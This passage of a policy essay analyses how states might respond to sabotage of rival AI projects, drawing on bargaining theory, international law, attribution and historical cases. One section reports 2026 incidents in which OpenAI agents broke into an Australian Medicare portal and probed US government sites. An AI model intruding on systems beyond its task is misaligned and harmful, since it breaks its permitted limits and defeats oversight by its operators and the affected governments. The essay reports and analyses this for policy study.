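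Sabotage complicates this because a cyberattack has a small direct cost but could lead to a nuclear war, so the cost k has to include that risk. If the attack costs 0.5 and a nuclear war would cost 80, k reaches the limit of 4.5 when the chance of nuclear war is 5 per cent. A declining state with these beliefs would attack if that chance were 3 per cent, but not if it were 10 per cent.

The example also assumes that a successful attack settles the matter permanently. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) objects that the usual theory doesn't specify how fighting resolves the commitment problem. The objection is particularly strong for sabotage, which usually only delays a project. At k = 1, an attack that could secure the whole future is worth 4.5, against 1 for waiting. If success would secure only 3 of the 10 future units before the rival recovered, the attack would also be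 worth 1, no better than waiting. A state that can only delay its rival therefore has less reason to start attacking, but once it has started, it has the same reason to attack again whenever the rival recovers.

### When the sabotaged state fears being overtaken

A successful attack may make the sabotaged state the declining one, because its training run is ruined while the saboteur's continues. The saboteur may say it only wanted to slow a dangerous race, but even if that is true, it will be tempted to use the extra months to get ahead.

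With the same numbers, the sabotaged state never gains by fighting if its later chance of winning stays at 0.45 or above, however little damage the war would do. If it expects that chance to fall to 0.1, it will fight whenever the damage would be below 4.5. So whether it can accept a delay depends more on what the saboteur does during that time than on how many months it has lost.

Even this is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the sabotaged state gets everything in dispute today as compensation. A saboteur that has just attacked would probably offer much less. If it offered half, the sabotaged state could not tolerate any decline in its later chance of winning if war would do little damage. The natural offer is for the saboteur to pause its own programme while its victim recovers. That would keep the later chance of winning near 0.5, but the saboteur could end the pause whenever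 it liked.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a similar problem: how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It identifies two difficulties, which would apply equally to China. A penalty for breaking a promise may look heavy today but be trivial to a state that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. The government's intentions may also change, because new people take office or because the prospect of dominance changes what current officials want. Beijing might not be reassured to hear that a leading laboratory was a private company. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind, which built the superhuman Go program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

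They are more hopeful when the rival is unsure what will happen. It may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If it gives each even odds, the chance of all three is one in eight, and a modest reassurance might be enough. The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, and then the promise has to last only until it does.

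Any settlement that limits chips or training runs is also weakened because the concession itself changes who will be stronger next year. Powell compares such disputes to those over Czechoslovakia at Munich and the Golan Heights in 1967, where the land was also a military asset. Fearon showed in a 1996 paper that states can avoid war through a series of small concessions, as long as each one changes the balance only slightly. Bargaining can fail when a small concession shifts the balance sharply, as giving up a mountain pass might, but Powell calculates that the shift has to be at least 25 points if war would destroy a fifth of the value.

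Negotiators over AI would need to know how much giving up chips would set a country back. If a country with a fifth fewer chips gets slightly worse models, they can trade chips for other things. But even a small reduction could be unacceptable if it decides which country is first to automate AI research. Powell treats a prize that only one side can have as another commitment problem, because the two sides could draw lots for it but the loser might refuse to honour the result. The same would be true of a draw for first place in superintelligence.

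Talks can also shift power by giving the other side time to act. Suppose the sabotaged state has secret access to its rival's data centres and could retaliate tonight. If it negotiates for a month, the rival's engineers may find and close off that access, or the rival may strike again. Powell treats the advantage of striking first as a commitment problem because a state that chooses to bargain hands that advantage to its rival. This is a strong reason to retaliate quickly, even for a government that would prefer to settle.

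Powell finds the same mechanism inside governments. Leaders may prefer to fight if victory would make them more likely to stay in office, even when both countries would gain from settling. A president who expected to lose power after accepting the loss from sabotage might retaliate for that reason alone, and the saboteur's offers to the country as a whole might not change his mind.

### Which state is likelier to attack

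MAIM is mainly about a state that attacks to stop its rival from gaining a monopoly on advanced AI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AGI) is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly than to prevent a rival's. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. Their analysis uses a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war, and considers three scenarios in which the pressure might lead to an attack. The abstract of a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks in general, which could include attacks short of war.

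Powell's logic suggests why. A state that already has a monopoly knows what it stands to lose, and its AI may make an attack more likely to work. In the example, raising p, the probability that an attack works, from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the losses the state would accept in order to attack from 4.5 to 7.8. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to attack from a weaker position, to avert a danger that may never arrive.

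The United States was in a comparable position early in the nuclear age. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the cost of staying ready to inflict greater harm on the Soviet Union than it could inflict on the United States. He feared that if this cost continued indefinitely, it would drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship, and the government would have to consider whether it had a duty to start the war at the best moment. Powell uses the letter to show that a state may think of attacking even when it believes it can deter its rival, because deterrence is expensive. Eisenhower had an advantage and was tempted to attack but did not, which fits both of Burdette and Demelash's conclusions, although one case is weak evidence.

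If they are right, the sabotaged state would more often be the one behind. It would have fewer ways to retaliate against its rival's AI and more reason to fear that the gap was becoming permanent. That state could be China or the United States, depending on who is ahead at the time.

The danger also depends on what leaders believe. According to the newsletter Import AI, the RAND version of the study raises a dilemma, because telling policymakers how powerful AI might become could make a preventive attack more likely. Rendall and colleagues observe that states have historically gone to war when they feared a rival's decisive advantage, but think officials will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would make preventive war less likely but leave them complacent about AI escaping human control. Serious sabotage of a frontier project would suggest that at least one government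 no longer dismissed superintelligence.

### Games in which both sides sabotage

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic. He models the contest between the United States and China as a series of games, starting with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side chooses once. Economic growth is highest when both cooperate, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. The payoffs below are invented but have the same structure, with the American payoff first in each cell.

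| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States gets one more unit by sabotaging, whatever China does, and China gets one more by sabotaging, whatever the United States does. Both therefore sabotage, and each ends up with 1 instead of the 3 it would have had if neither did.

Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each makes the situation less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps people cooperate. With the payoffs above, a threat to answer sabotage with permanent sabotage is enough to keep the peace if each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. A likely reason for the difference is that an early gain in AI could make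 later rounds unequal and leave the injured side unable to punish the other, which would be another case of the commitment problem.

A game in which both states choose once, at the same time, cannot show whether a sabotaged state would accept the loss, because neither state can respond. It also predicts much more sabotage than anyone has observed, though covert attacks could have gone unnoticed. The outcome depends on the structure of the payoffs, and Root himself finds that it can change when he includes the accumulating risks of misuse, proliferation and loss of control. Those risks threaten both countries, so they could give both a reason to cooperate on preventing the spread of dangerous systems.

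Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result for the decision to race. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them reaches AGI first. Both tend to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of going faster. When the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, though it acknowledges that the room for one currently appears limited. These models cannot establish the real payoffs, but they suggest that a government would accept a delay more easily if it thought its own project was dangerous, because it would already have a reason to slow down.

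### Would advanced AI shift power suddenly?

The commitment problem is serious only if AI can cause a large, rapid shift in power. Those who expect automated research to bring a decisive strategic advantage think it can. In Powell's terms, they expect a large Δ (the shift in power) in a single period, with too little time to negotiate a new settlement.

James Fearon, who devised the 1995 bargaining model, disagrees in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that AGI is unlikely to end the basic condition of the nuclear age, in which a state can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Great wealth and better conventional forces do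 not remove this protection, so even a huge economic boost from AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another.

The leading state could escape mutual vulnerability only with a first strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are extremely difficult. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stores almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. The target could add decoys, randomise its movements and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. He mentions a suggestion that the three largest nuclear powers could keep missile submarines in lakes, such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, if the oceans became transparent. A missile shield would face manoeuvring missiles and decoys, and even a perfect one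 would not stop someone smuggling a bomb into a port. Delaney likewise lists nuclear deterrence among the reasons to doubt that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage.

If Fearon is right, AI puts much less of the future at stake. Suppose nuclear weapons protect 8 of the 10 future units, such as the country's territory and independence, and the AI race decides the other 2. The declining state would then attack only if the cost were below 0.5, rather than 4.5. It might still try a cheap and safe cyberattack, but it would not run a serious risk of nuclear war. The sabotaged state would have equally good reason to accept the loss.

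Even if Fearon is right, some dangerous fears remain. He concludes that a nuclear power could probably survive, but he accepts that AI might give one side an advantage over marginal territory. A government may also worry about economic decline or political subversion, which nuclear weapons do little to prevent. And although a state can repair a weakness in its deterrent, it might be vulnerable until it does. Fearon thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely even then. He worries more that in an intense crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike.

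In another chapter of the same volume, Miles Brundage, who expects much faster progress, warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought its rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. So Fearon's engineering arguments would calm a crisis only if the frightened state believed them.

Mazarr questions whether the shift would be fast. He expects gradual, uneven progress, partly because biology, scientific discovery and strategic decisions involve so many interacting causes that greater intelligence would not bring proportionate gains. Discoveries need testing and factories need building, so many advantages would take years to matter in practice. He also expects developers to need new methods beyond today's language models, which would make progress still more uneven. If he is right, the balance of power would shift in small steps, and the two governments would have time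 to bargain after each one.

However, gradual progress can still produce a large gap. If AI assistance lets one country's laboratories work twice as fast as the other's, a three-month lead becomes a nine-month lead after half a year. Mazarr argues more convincingly that a lead in AI research takes time to become military or economic power. That makes an immediate collapse in bargaining power unlikely, though he accepts that a single, profound threshold would change his assessment.

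The case against a sudden shift therefore seems stronger for conquest than for other kinds of influence. Fearon's and Mazarr's arguments also support each other, since a slow shift would give a state time to repair its nuclear deterrent. Both are reasons to accept the loss after a limited attack, though neither rules out rapid change.

### Knowing when the danger is near

A state that wanted to attack only at the last safe moment would have to recognise that moment, and AI Frontiers argues that it probably could not. Intelligence agencies can count chips and watch data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much and would not show up in satellite photographs. Senior officials from two American administrations said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, which had cost far less to develop than American companies' models. Research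 is also spread over many laboratories and sites, and progress could come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow.

A state could overestimate or underestimate its rival's progress in AI. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, decide that Beijing was about to pull ahead, and sabotage a harmless project. It might also miss a new kind of model altogether. Rivals would have reason to encourage underestimation by pretending to be less advanced than they were. Each side might also attack first because it expected the other to attack on poor evidence.

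The two-period example shows how little evidence might be enough for a state to attack. Suppose the state is unsure whether its chance of winning will fall from 0.5 to 0.1 or stay where it is. At k = 0.5, it attacks if it thinks the chance of a fall is more than one in eight. At k = 4, the chance has to be more than one in two. A government that loses little by sabotage could therefore act sensibly, by its own standards, and still be wrong about the danger most of the time. The states it attacked by mistake would have trouble believing its explanation.

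The main reply, from Delaney, is that if the transition to superintelligence takes months or years, China would probably have time to notice and respond. A sudden leap could catch China unawares, but that would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress. This weakens the case for attacking early, because a state that can watch for another month and still act in time has good reason to wait. Officials did not foresee DeepSeek's success, but this doesn't refute Delaney, because failing to foresee a competitor doing more with less is a smaller failure than missing a rival's approach to dominance.

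Mazarr sees no obvious threshold at which to attack a rival's AI project, and adds that a project that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent the attack. A government that waited for certainty might therefore wait too long. He and Delaney could both be right, because it is easier to see that a rival is making rapid progress than to know when that progress will become dangerous.

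Uncertainty may also hold leaders back. The abstract of RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says that doubt about AGI could make the pressure to attack especially strong, or could discourage leaders from taking great risks while the size and nearness of the danger are unclear. The example above suggests that the choice of weapon would often determine which effect is stronger. A one-in-five chance that the rival is near a breakthrough would justify the cheap attack but not the expensive one.

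For the same reason, better intelligence would not always make peace more likely. It would prevent attacks on harmless projects, but it could also confirm that a rival was about to pull far ahead, just as British officials became more certain about Hitler. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume as Fearon, is more optimistic, arguing that a faster, more transparent race could be safer than a long period in which nobody knows who is ahead. That would help with fears based on misunderstanding, but not if the fears were correct and the shift was so large that no credible promise could make up for it.

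After an attack, though, the sabotaged state needs to know more specifically whether the saboteur is using the delay to overtake it. If the saboteur offers to pause its own AI work, the offer is worth little unless the sabotaged state can check it, because the work could continue in secret at another site. Letting the sabotaged state's inspectors into the saboteur's laboratories would be more convincing, but what they learned could help their own country catch up. The saboteur would have to accept that risk even though it attacked because it feared its rival's progress.

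## How the form of an attack and doubt about its author change the response

Leaders respond to the way an attack was carried out as well as to the amount of damage it did. If one attack on an AI laboratory corrupts some files and another kills forty technicians, no government would treat them alike, even if each delays the laboratory's work by three months. Leaders also often have to respond before they know who the saboteur was, or whether the damage was sabotage at all.

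### What makes an attack harder to absorb

Deaths probably matter most, because the victims' families, the press and the opposition will want to know how the government will respond. In the earlier example, the critical risk was 2 per cent when accepting the loss was worth 6. It would rise to 5 per cent if deaths reduced that value to 0.

Physical damage usually takes longer to repair than damage to files. An attacker that blows up a building has also shown that it is willing to do something great powers rarely do to each other in peacetime, so its victim has to wonder what else the attacker might do.

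A state can tolerate reversible damage more easily because waiting harms it less. Reversibility also helps a saboteur that wants to bargain. It can offer to restore a model's weights if it encrypted them and kept the key, but if it wiped them, it can only promise not to do so again.

Publicity creates audience costs even if the president has said nothing, because voters who know about an attack will judge the response. Location matters too. An attack on an American company's data centre in the Persian Gulf would anger Washington less than the same attack in Ohio, but it would bring the host country into the dispute.

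The last feature is harm to other systems that share the data centre. A site that trains a frontier model might also process hospital records, bank payments or military logistics, and the victim would see what had stopped working without knowing which system the saboteur meant to hit. Delaney warns that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack may look more escalatory than the attacker intended. He suggests that those who want MAIM to work should build data centres in remote places, away from critical civilian and military infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and carry less risk of escalation. A government that mainly wanted to avoid being attacked might instead house its AI projects alongside systems that a rival would be afraid to hit, at some risk to its own citizens.

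The three cases below come from different parts of the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

| | Silently corrupted model | Unexplained data-centre fire | Conventional missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | None directly | Possibly a few staff | Probably some staff |
| Physical damage | None | Perhaps severe, at one site | Severe, at one or more sites |
| Reversibility | High for the files, lower for trust in the model | Months of rebuilding | Months or years of rebuilding |
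| Publicity | Low if the company keeps quiet | High for the fire, low for its cause | Immediate and worldwide |
| Home soil | Yes, though the intruder may never have entered the country | Yes | Yes |
| Shared systems | Few, unless the model is already in use | The site's other customers | The site's other customers, and nuclear warning systems |

### A corrupted model, a fire and a missile

The corrupted model is the easiest attack to tolerate. Nobody has died, the public doesn't know, and the company can probably start again from a clean copy. Engineers may not find the corruption until months later, when an immediate response is no longer possible and a few more weeks of investigation would make little difference.

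The main exception is a model that the armed forces already use. If a corrupted model helps them analyse intelligence or choose targets, leaders have to consider whether those systems would fail in a war, and they may conclude that the rival was preparing for one. Withdrawing the model until engineers have checked it would be slow and embarrassing, but it would deal with the danger better than retaliation. A government could do this calmly in a quiet year, but would find it much harder if it discovered the corruption during a naval standoff.

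A fire is more awkward because it is plainly visible but its cause is often hard to establish. Data centres sometimes catch fire by accident. In September 2025, a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon took hundreds of public services offline. A saboteur could disguise an attack as such an accident. Delaney suggests that China might covertly hire American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, damage grid connections or even blow up data centres. Even if the police caught the man who started a fire, he might not know who was paying him.

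For a few weeks, uncertainty would help a government that wanted restraint, since ministers could truthfully say they were waiting for the investigators. Waiting would become harder to defend if a senator named a culprit on television, and much harder if a second data centre burned down.

A missile attack may be most dangerous before the missile lands. Washington would have about half an hour to decide whether a Chinese missile was carrying a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and Delaney thinks this ambiguity might make Beijing especially reluctant to launch. An American strike on China would raise a similar problem, because B-2 bombers can carry either conventional or nuclear bombs.

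A saboteur could reduce the danger by launching one missile at a site far from any nuclear forces, since one warhead could not disarm a nuclear power. It could also announce the target beforehand so the staff could escape, although the other government would have to trust an enemy's claim about the warhead. Neither precaution would help much if the saboteur needed thirty missiles because the AI project was spread over thirty sites.

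Even if the missile did no more damage than the fire, the loss would be far harder to accept, because everyone would know who had attacked and nobody could call it an accident. Restraint would then depend almost entirely on fear of nuclear war.

### What counts as an armed attack

The United Nations Charter prohibits states from using force against each other, but Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs". In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that their scale and effects distinguish them from lesser ones. On this view, a state can suffer an illegal use of force without gaining the right to reply with force.

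The United States rejects that gap. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that the right of self-defence potentially applies against any illegal use of force, including one carried out by cyber means. China has been much more cautious about applying the law of self-defence to cyberspace, partly because it fears making cyber war seem legitimate. So if each country sabotaged the other in the same way, Washington could more easily claim a right to use force, while Beijing would have to explain why its earlier caution no longer applied.

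*Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is the most detailed guide to how existing law covers cyber operations. It is a non-binding work by experts whom NATO's cyber defence centre brought together. They applied the court's test of scale and effects and agreed that a cyber operation would be an armed attack if it seriously injured or killed a number of people or significantly damaged property. They disagreed about operations with severe consequences but no physical harm, such as one that crashed a major stock exchange. They also disagreed about Stuxnet, even though that malware wrecked Iranian centrifuges. France went further in 2019, saying that considerable economic damage might be enough.

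A corrupted training run would therefore probably fall below the threshold on most readings, although France could argue that a loss of several billion dollars crossed it. International law doesn't generally forbid espionage, such as copying the weights. Arson by a rival's agents would be a use of force, and might be an armed attack if it destroyed a large site or killed many people. The missile strike would almost certainly be an armed attack.

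Below the threshold, a victim may take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts meant to make another state stop breaking the law. They must be proportionate, must not involve force, and should be reversible where possible. Temporarily blocking the saboteur's access to its own training cluster might qualify, but destroying its best model as punishment would not. A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country breaks the law itself.

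The saboteur's legal position is weak. A government that attacks an AI project because it fears what the project may become in two years is not answering an armed attack, and it would struggle to show that one was imminent. The law of armed conflict allows attacks on some data centres once a war has begun, but it would not excuse starting the war. The data centre must make an effective contribution to military action, destroying it must offer a definite military advantage, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive.

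Washington and Beijing are unlikely to base a decision about national survival on the UN Charter. The law probably matters more for how they describe the attack. A president who wants to accept the loss can call the attack "malicious cyber activity", which commits him to very little. Calling it an "armed attack" implies a right to use force and invites allies to join in.

### How sure a government can be

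The law also requires a state that claims self-defence to show who attacked it. The United States blamed Iran for a mine that damaged an American warship in the Persian Gulf in 1988. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the International Court of Justice found the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". A cabinet can act without enough proof to satisfy a court, but it needs some idea of how likely it is to be wrong about the attacker.

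Suppose that 5 per cent of serious training failures are sabotage and the rest are ordinary faults. After one such failure, investigators find an unexplained login from the night before. They judge that such a login is ten times as likely in a case of sabotage as in a case of ordinary fault. The login raises the probability of sabotage to about 34 per cent, so an ordinary fault is still the more likely cause.

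Suppose 50 of 1,000 failures are sabotage, and a strange login appears in 60 per cent of the sabotage cases and 6 per cent of the rest. It will then appear in 30 sabotage cases and 57 others, so sabotage accounts for 30 of the 87 failures with a strange login, or about 34 per cent. An ordinary fault is still the more likely cause, even though a strange login is ten times as likely in a sabotage case.

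The same calculation is quicker with odds. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial odds by how much more likely the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. Here that factor is ten, so the odds of sabotage rise from 5:95 to 50:95. If the government had initially put the chance of sabotage at 30 per cent, the odds would rise from 30:70 to 300:70, a probability of about 81 per cent.

Two cabinets could thus see the same login, reason correctly and reach opposite conclusions, because they held different beliefs before the failure about how likely sabotage was. Those beliefs depend on politics as much as on engineering. An estimate of 5 per cent might be reasonable in a quiet year, and 30 per cent in a month of threats. This creates a problem for MAIM, because a state that has publicly threatened to sabotage its rivals' AI projects will come under suspicion whenever one of those projects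 has an accident.

A second, independent clue that is also ten times as likely under sabotage would raise the probability of sabotage from 34 to 84 per cent. But if both clues come from the same faulty logging system, the second adds little or nothing. The possibility of forgery also weakens evidence. Code that resembles a Chinese intelligence service's earlier work is strong evidence of Chinese involvement if nobody else would write it, but much weaker evidence if another state has studied that work and wants China and the United States to fight.

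An incident could also be sabotage without China being responsible. If sabotage is 81 per cent likely, and China would be responsible for 70 per cent of such attacks, the chance that China did it is about 57 per cent.

This doubt lowers the value of retaliation. In the earlier example, mild retaliation was worth 8 and accepting the loss 6, so the critical risk was about 1 per cent. Suppose hitting an innocent country is worth only 2, because it does nothing to the real saboteur and makes a new enemy. Retaliation then makes sense only if the government is more than two-thirds sure of the culprit, even with no risk of war. At 57 per cent, it should wait. If it was 81 per cent sure that China was responsible, it could retaliate, but its critical risk would fall to about 0.4 per cent.

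A government that is 57 per cent sure who attacked it can still act. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), a RAND report on AI-enabled cyberattacks, offers policymakers questions to guide decisions about diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, intelligence and military action, as well as work with private companies. These measures need different amounts of certainty. The government could improve its security on almost no evidence and privately ask for an explanation on a strong suspicion, but it should want far more evidence before damaging another country's laboratory. If it turns out to be wrong, it can withdraw a private question or lift a financial sanction.

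### Why both sides might keep quiet

A government that is sure who attacked it may still say nothing. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson explains why rivals sometimes help hide each other's covert operations. Exposure would pressure leaders to respond, while silence lets each side signal that it wants to limit the conflict. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. American leaders knew this from intelligence but did not tell the public because they feared demands for a wider war.

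AI sabotage could work in the same way. The laboratory would announce a technical fault, the saboteur would deny involvement if asked, and the two governments would deal with the matter privately or not at all. Neither president would look weak, because only a small circle would know about the sabotage.

This kind of secret might be harder to keep than it was in Korea. The victim would probably be a private company, with investors, customers and engineers who talk to each other. Since 2023, American listed companies have had to disclose a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, unless the attorney general finds that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. Beijing has more control over its companies and press, so it could probably keep an attack quiet for longer. If the secret came out a year later, leaders would have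 to answer for both the attack's consequences and their own silence.

Secrecy also weakens the saboteur's message. To change a rival's behaviour, the saboteur has to make the rival understand who attacked, what the attacker objects to and what would make the attacks stop. A company that mistakes the sabotage for a software bug will fix the bug and carry on, so the saboteur may gain a few weeks but will not have forced the company to change course.

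One solution is to hide the attack from the public and explain it privately to the other government. Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in a 2017 article that covert action can communicate resolve this way, because rival leaders can often see it and tell that it was costly or risky. But a private message needs a channel both sides trust, and it would give the rival a confession that it could publish at any time. The message would also do little to deter other countries with AI projects, because they would not hear it.

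A sabotaged state that stays silent can still choose either restraint or retaliation. The main danger is that the saboteur may take silence as permission. If the state knows who the saboteur is, a private warning would reduce this danger, and so would closing the route used in the attack.

### When the intruder is an AI agent

Since 2026, investigators have also had to consider whether an attack came from an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

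Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents that the government tabled in parliament. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the event, by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Officials then worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

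The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern". But his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency.

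ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Marles also asked whether the intrusion was a crime. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. In November, the government announced a new AI safety regulator, mandatory reporting of AI security breaches and independent evaluation of frontier models, as The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported. These measures targeted AI companies rather than the United States.

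Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, a report from the research organisation Transluce, that agents had also made more than 200,000 requests to a US Education Department site on 17 June, including one crude, unsuccessful hacking attempt. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* describes another agent that used login details it had found online to reach public Census Bureau information. OpenAI said that none of these incidents was a breach, and the agencies reported no harm or loss of private data.

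Politicians in Washington treated the matter as a failure of control. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* quotes Representative Jay Obernolte calling it "another example of a loss of human control". In October, Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

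Both governments responded mildly, but the harm was small, OpenAI admitted to much of the activity, and the company was either domestic or from an allied country. These cases don't show how Washington would react if a Chinese company's agent broke into an American laboratory and deleted a model. Such an attack is plausible, since OpenAI agents also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

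The cases are more informative about attribution. Cable and colleagues had good evidence linking OpenAI to the requests to the Education Department site. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and almost all of those fitted a single question from a public test of web research. Similar attempts on Canada's national archive used tactics they had seen from OpenAI agents, but they did not confidently attribute those attempts to the company. Gulf News reported in *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites* that Transluce could not establish that OpenAI's agents were behind suspicious activity involving the Navy, the Justice Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A hostile intelligence service would be unlikely to identify itself in its requests and might well use someone else's tag.

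Adding an unauthorised agent to the Bayesian example makes a hostile state a less likely culprit. Suppose the starting chances are 5 per cent for a hostile state, 5 per cent for an unauthorised agent and 90 per cent for an ordinary fault, and that either kind of intruder is ten times as likely as a fault to leave a strange login. Once such a login is found, the chance that a hostile state was responsible is about 26 per cent, down from 34 without the agent. A frightened government that starts at 30 per cent for a hostile state and 5 per cent for an agent would still mostly suspect its rival, at about 72 per cent, down from 81.

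Legal responsibility depends on whose agent it was. A state would not normally be responsible for a private company's agent acting on its own, unless the state had directed or controlled what the agent did. It probably would be responsible for an agent run by its armed forces, because a state answers for its official bodies even when they exceed their instructions. A laboratory with a large defence contract falls between these two cases, and a rival might not accept that it was truly private.

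A saboteur could exploit this uncertainty by blaming a deliberate attack on a runaway AI agent. The victim might even welcome the excuse, because it could then demand an apology and better safeguards instead of retaliating. But if states used the excuse too often, other states would stop believing it, even when it was true.

The developer holds most of the records that would settle the matter. In the Medicare case, the government hadn't noticed the intrusion and learned of it only because OpenAI had searched its own logs. If an American AI agent damaged a Chinese training run, Beijing would have to rely on an American company to find the evidence and hand over all of it. If the company had stayed silent for 83 days, Beijing would find its account hard to believe even if it were entirely true.

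## How states have responded when strategic programmes were sabotaged

Nobody has publicly documented a state sabotaging a rival's frontier AI project, so the closest evidence comes from attacks on other programmes that governments considered vital, most of them nuclear. These cases are usually taken to show that states don't retaliate for sabotage, which holds fairly well for the first weeks after a single, limited attack. But several victims responded later or in another field, and most of them were much weaker than their attackers.

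| Attack | Time lost | Attacker's identity | Response at once | Later response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Disputed, perhaps very little | Israel, openly | Protest at the UN | A larger, secret weapons programme |
| Syria's reactor, 2007 | Apparently permanent | Israel, which kept silent until 2018 | Denial | No known second reactor |
| Stuxnet on Iran's centrifuges, discovered 2010 | Disputed, up to two years | Suspected; press reports named the US and Israel in 2012 | Repairs | Cyberattacks and more enrichment |
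| Iran's nuclear sites, June 2025 | More than a year | Israel and the US, openly | Missiles at Israel and a US base | Ban on inspectors at the bombed sites |
| Russian bombers, June 2025 | Permanent for some aircraft | Ukraine, openly | Conventional bombardment | No nuclear use |
| Amazon data centres in the Gulf, March 2026 | Over six months, and some sites for good | Iran, openly | Customers moved their data | New defences under discussion |

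### Two reactors

Israel sabotaged Iraq's nuclear programme before it resorted to an air strike. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005), recounts that Israeli agents set off explosions at a French factory near Toulouse in April 1979, damaging reactor cores intended for Iraq. They may also have murdered three engineers who worked for the Iraqi programme. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s took less than two minutes to destroy the larger of the two French reactors at Osirak, which had not yet started operating.

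Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later claimed that the raid had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Reiter doubts that it caused any substantial delay. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. Israel, which carried out the raid, had the highest estimate of how much the reactor could make, at 8 kilograms a year, while the CIA estimated 1 kilogram. At those rates, Iraq would have needed either less than eight months or five years to make enough for one bomb, and it would have had to evade every inspection. That would have been hard, because it meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times while French technicians worked there every day. France could also have stopped supplying fuel.

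Saddam Hussein complained to the United Nations, whose Security Council condemned the raid, but he did not strike back. Iraq had been at war with Iran since the previous September and could hardly have fought Israel as well. It turned to enriching uranium in secret. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said in 2003 that the programme grew from 400 people to 7,000 and from $400 million to $10 billion. Other claims of his have proved unreliable, so those figures may be too high.

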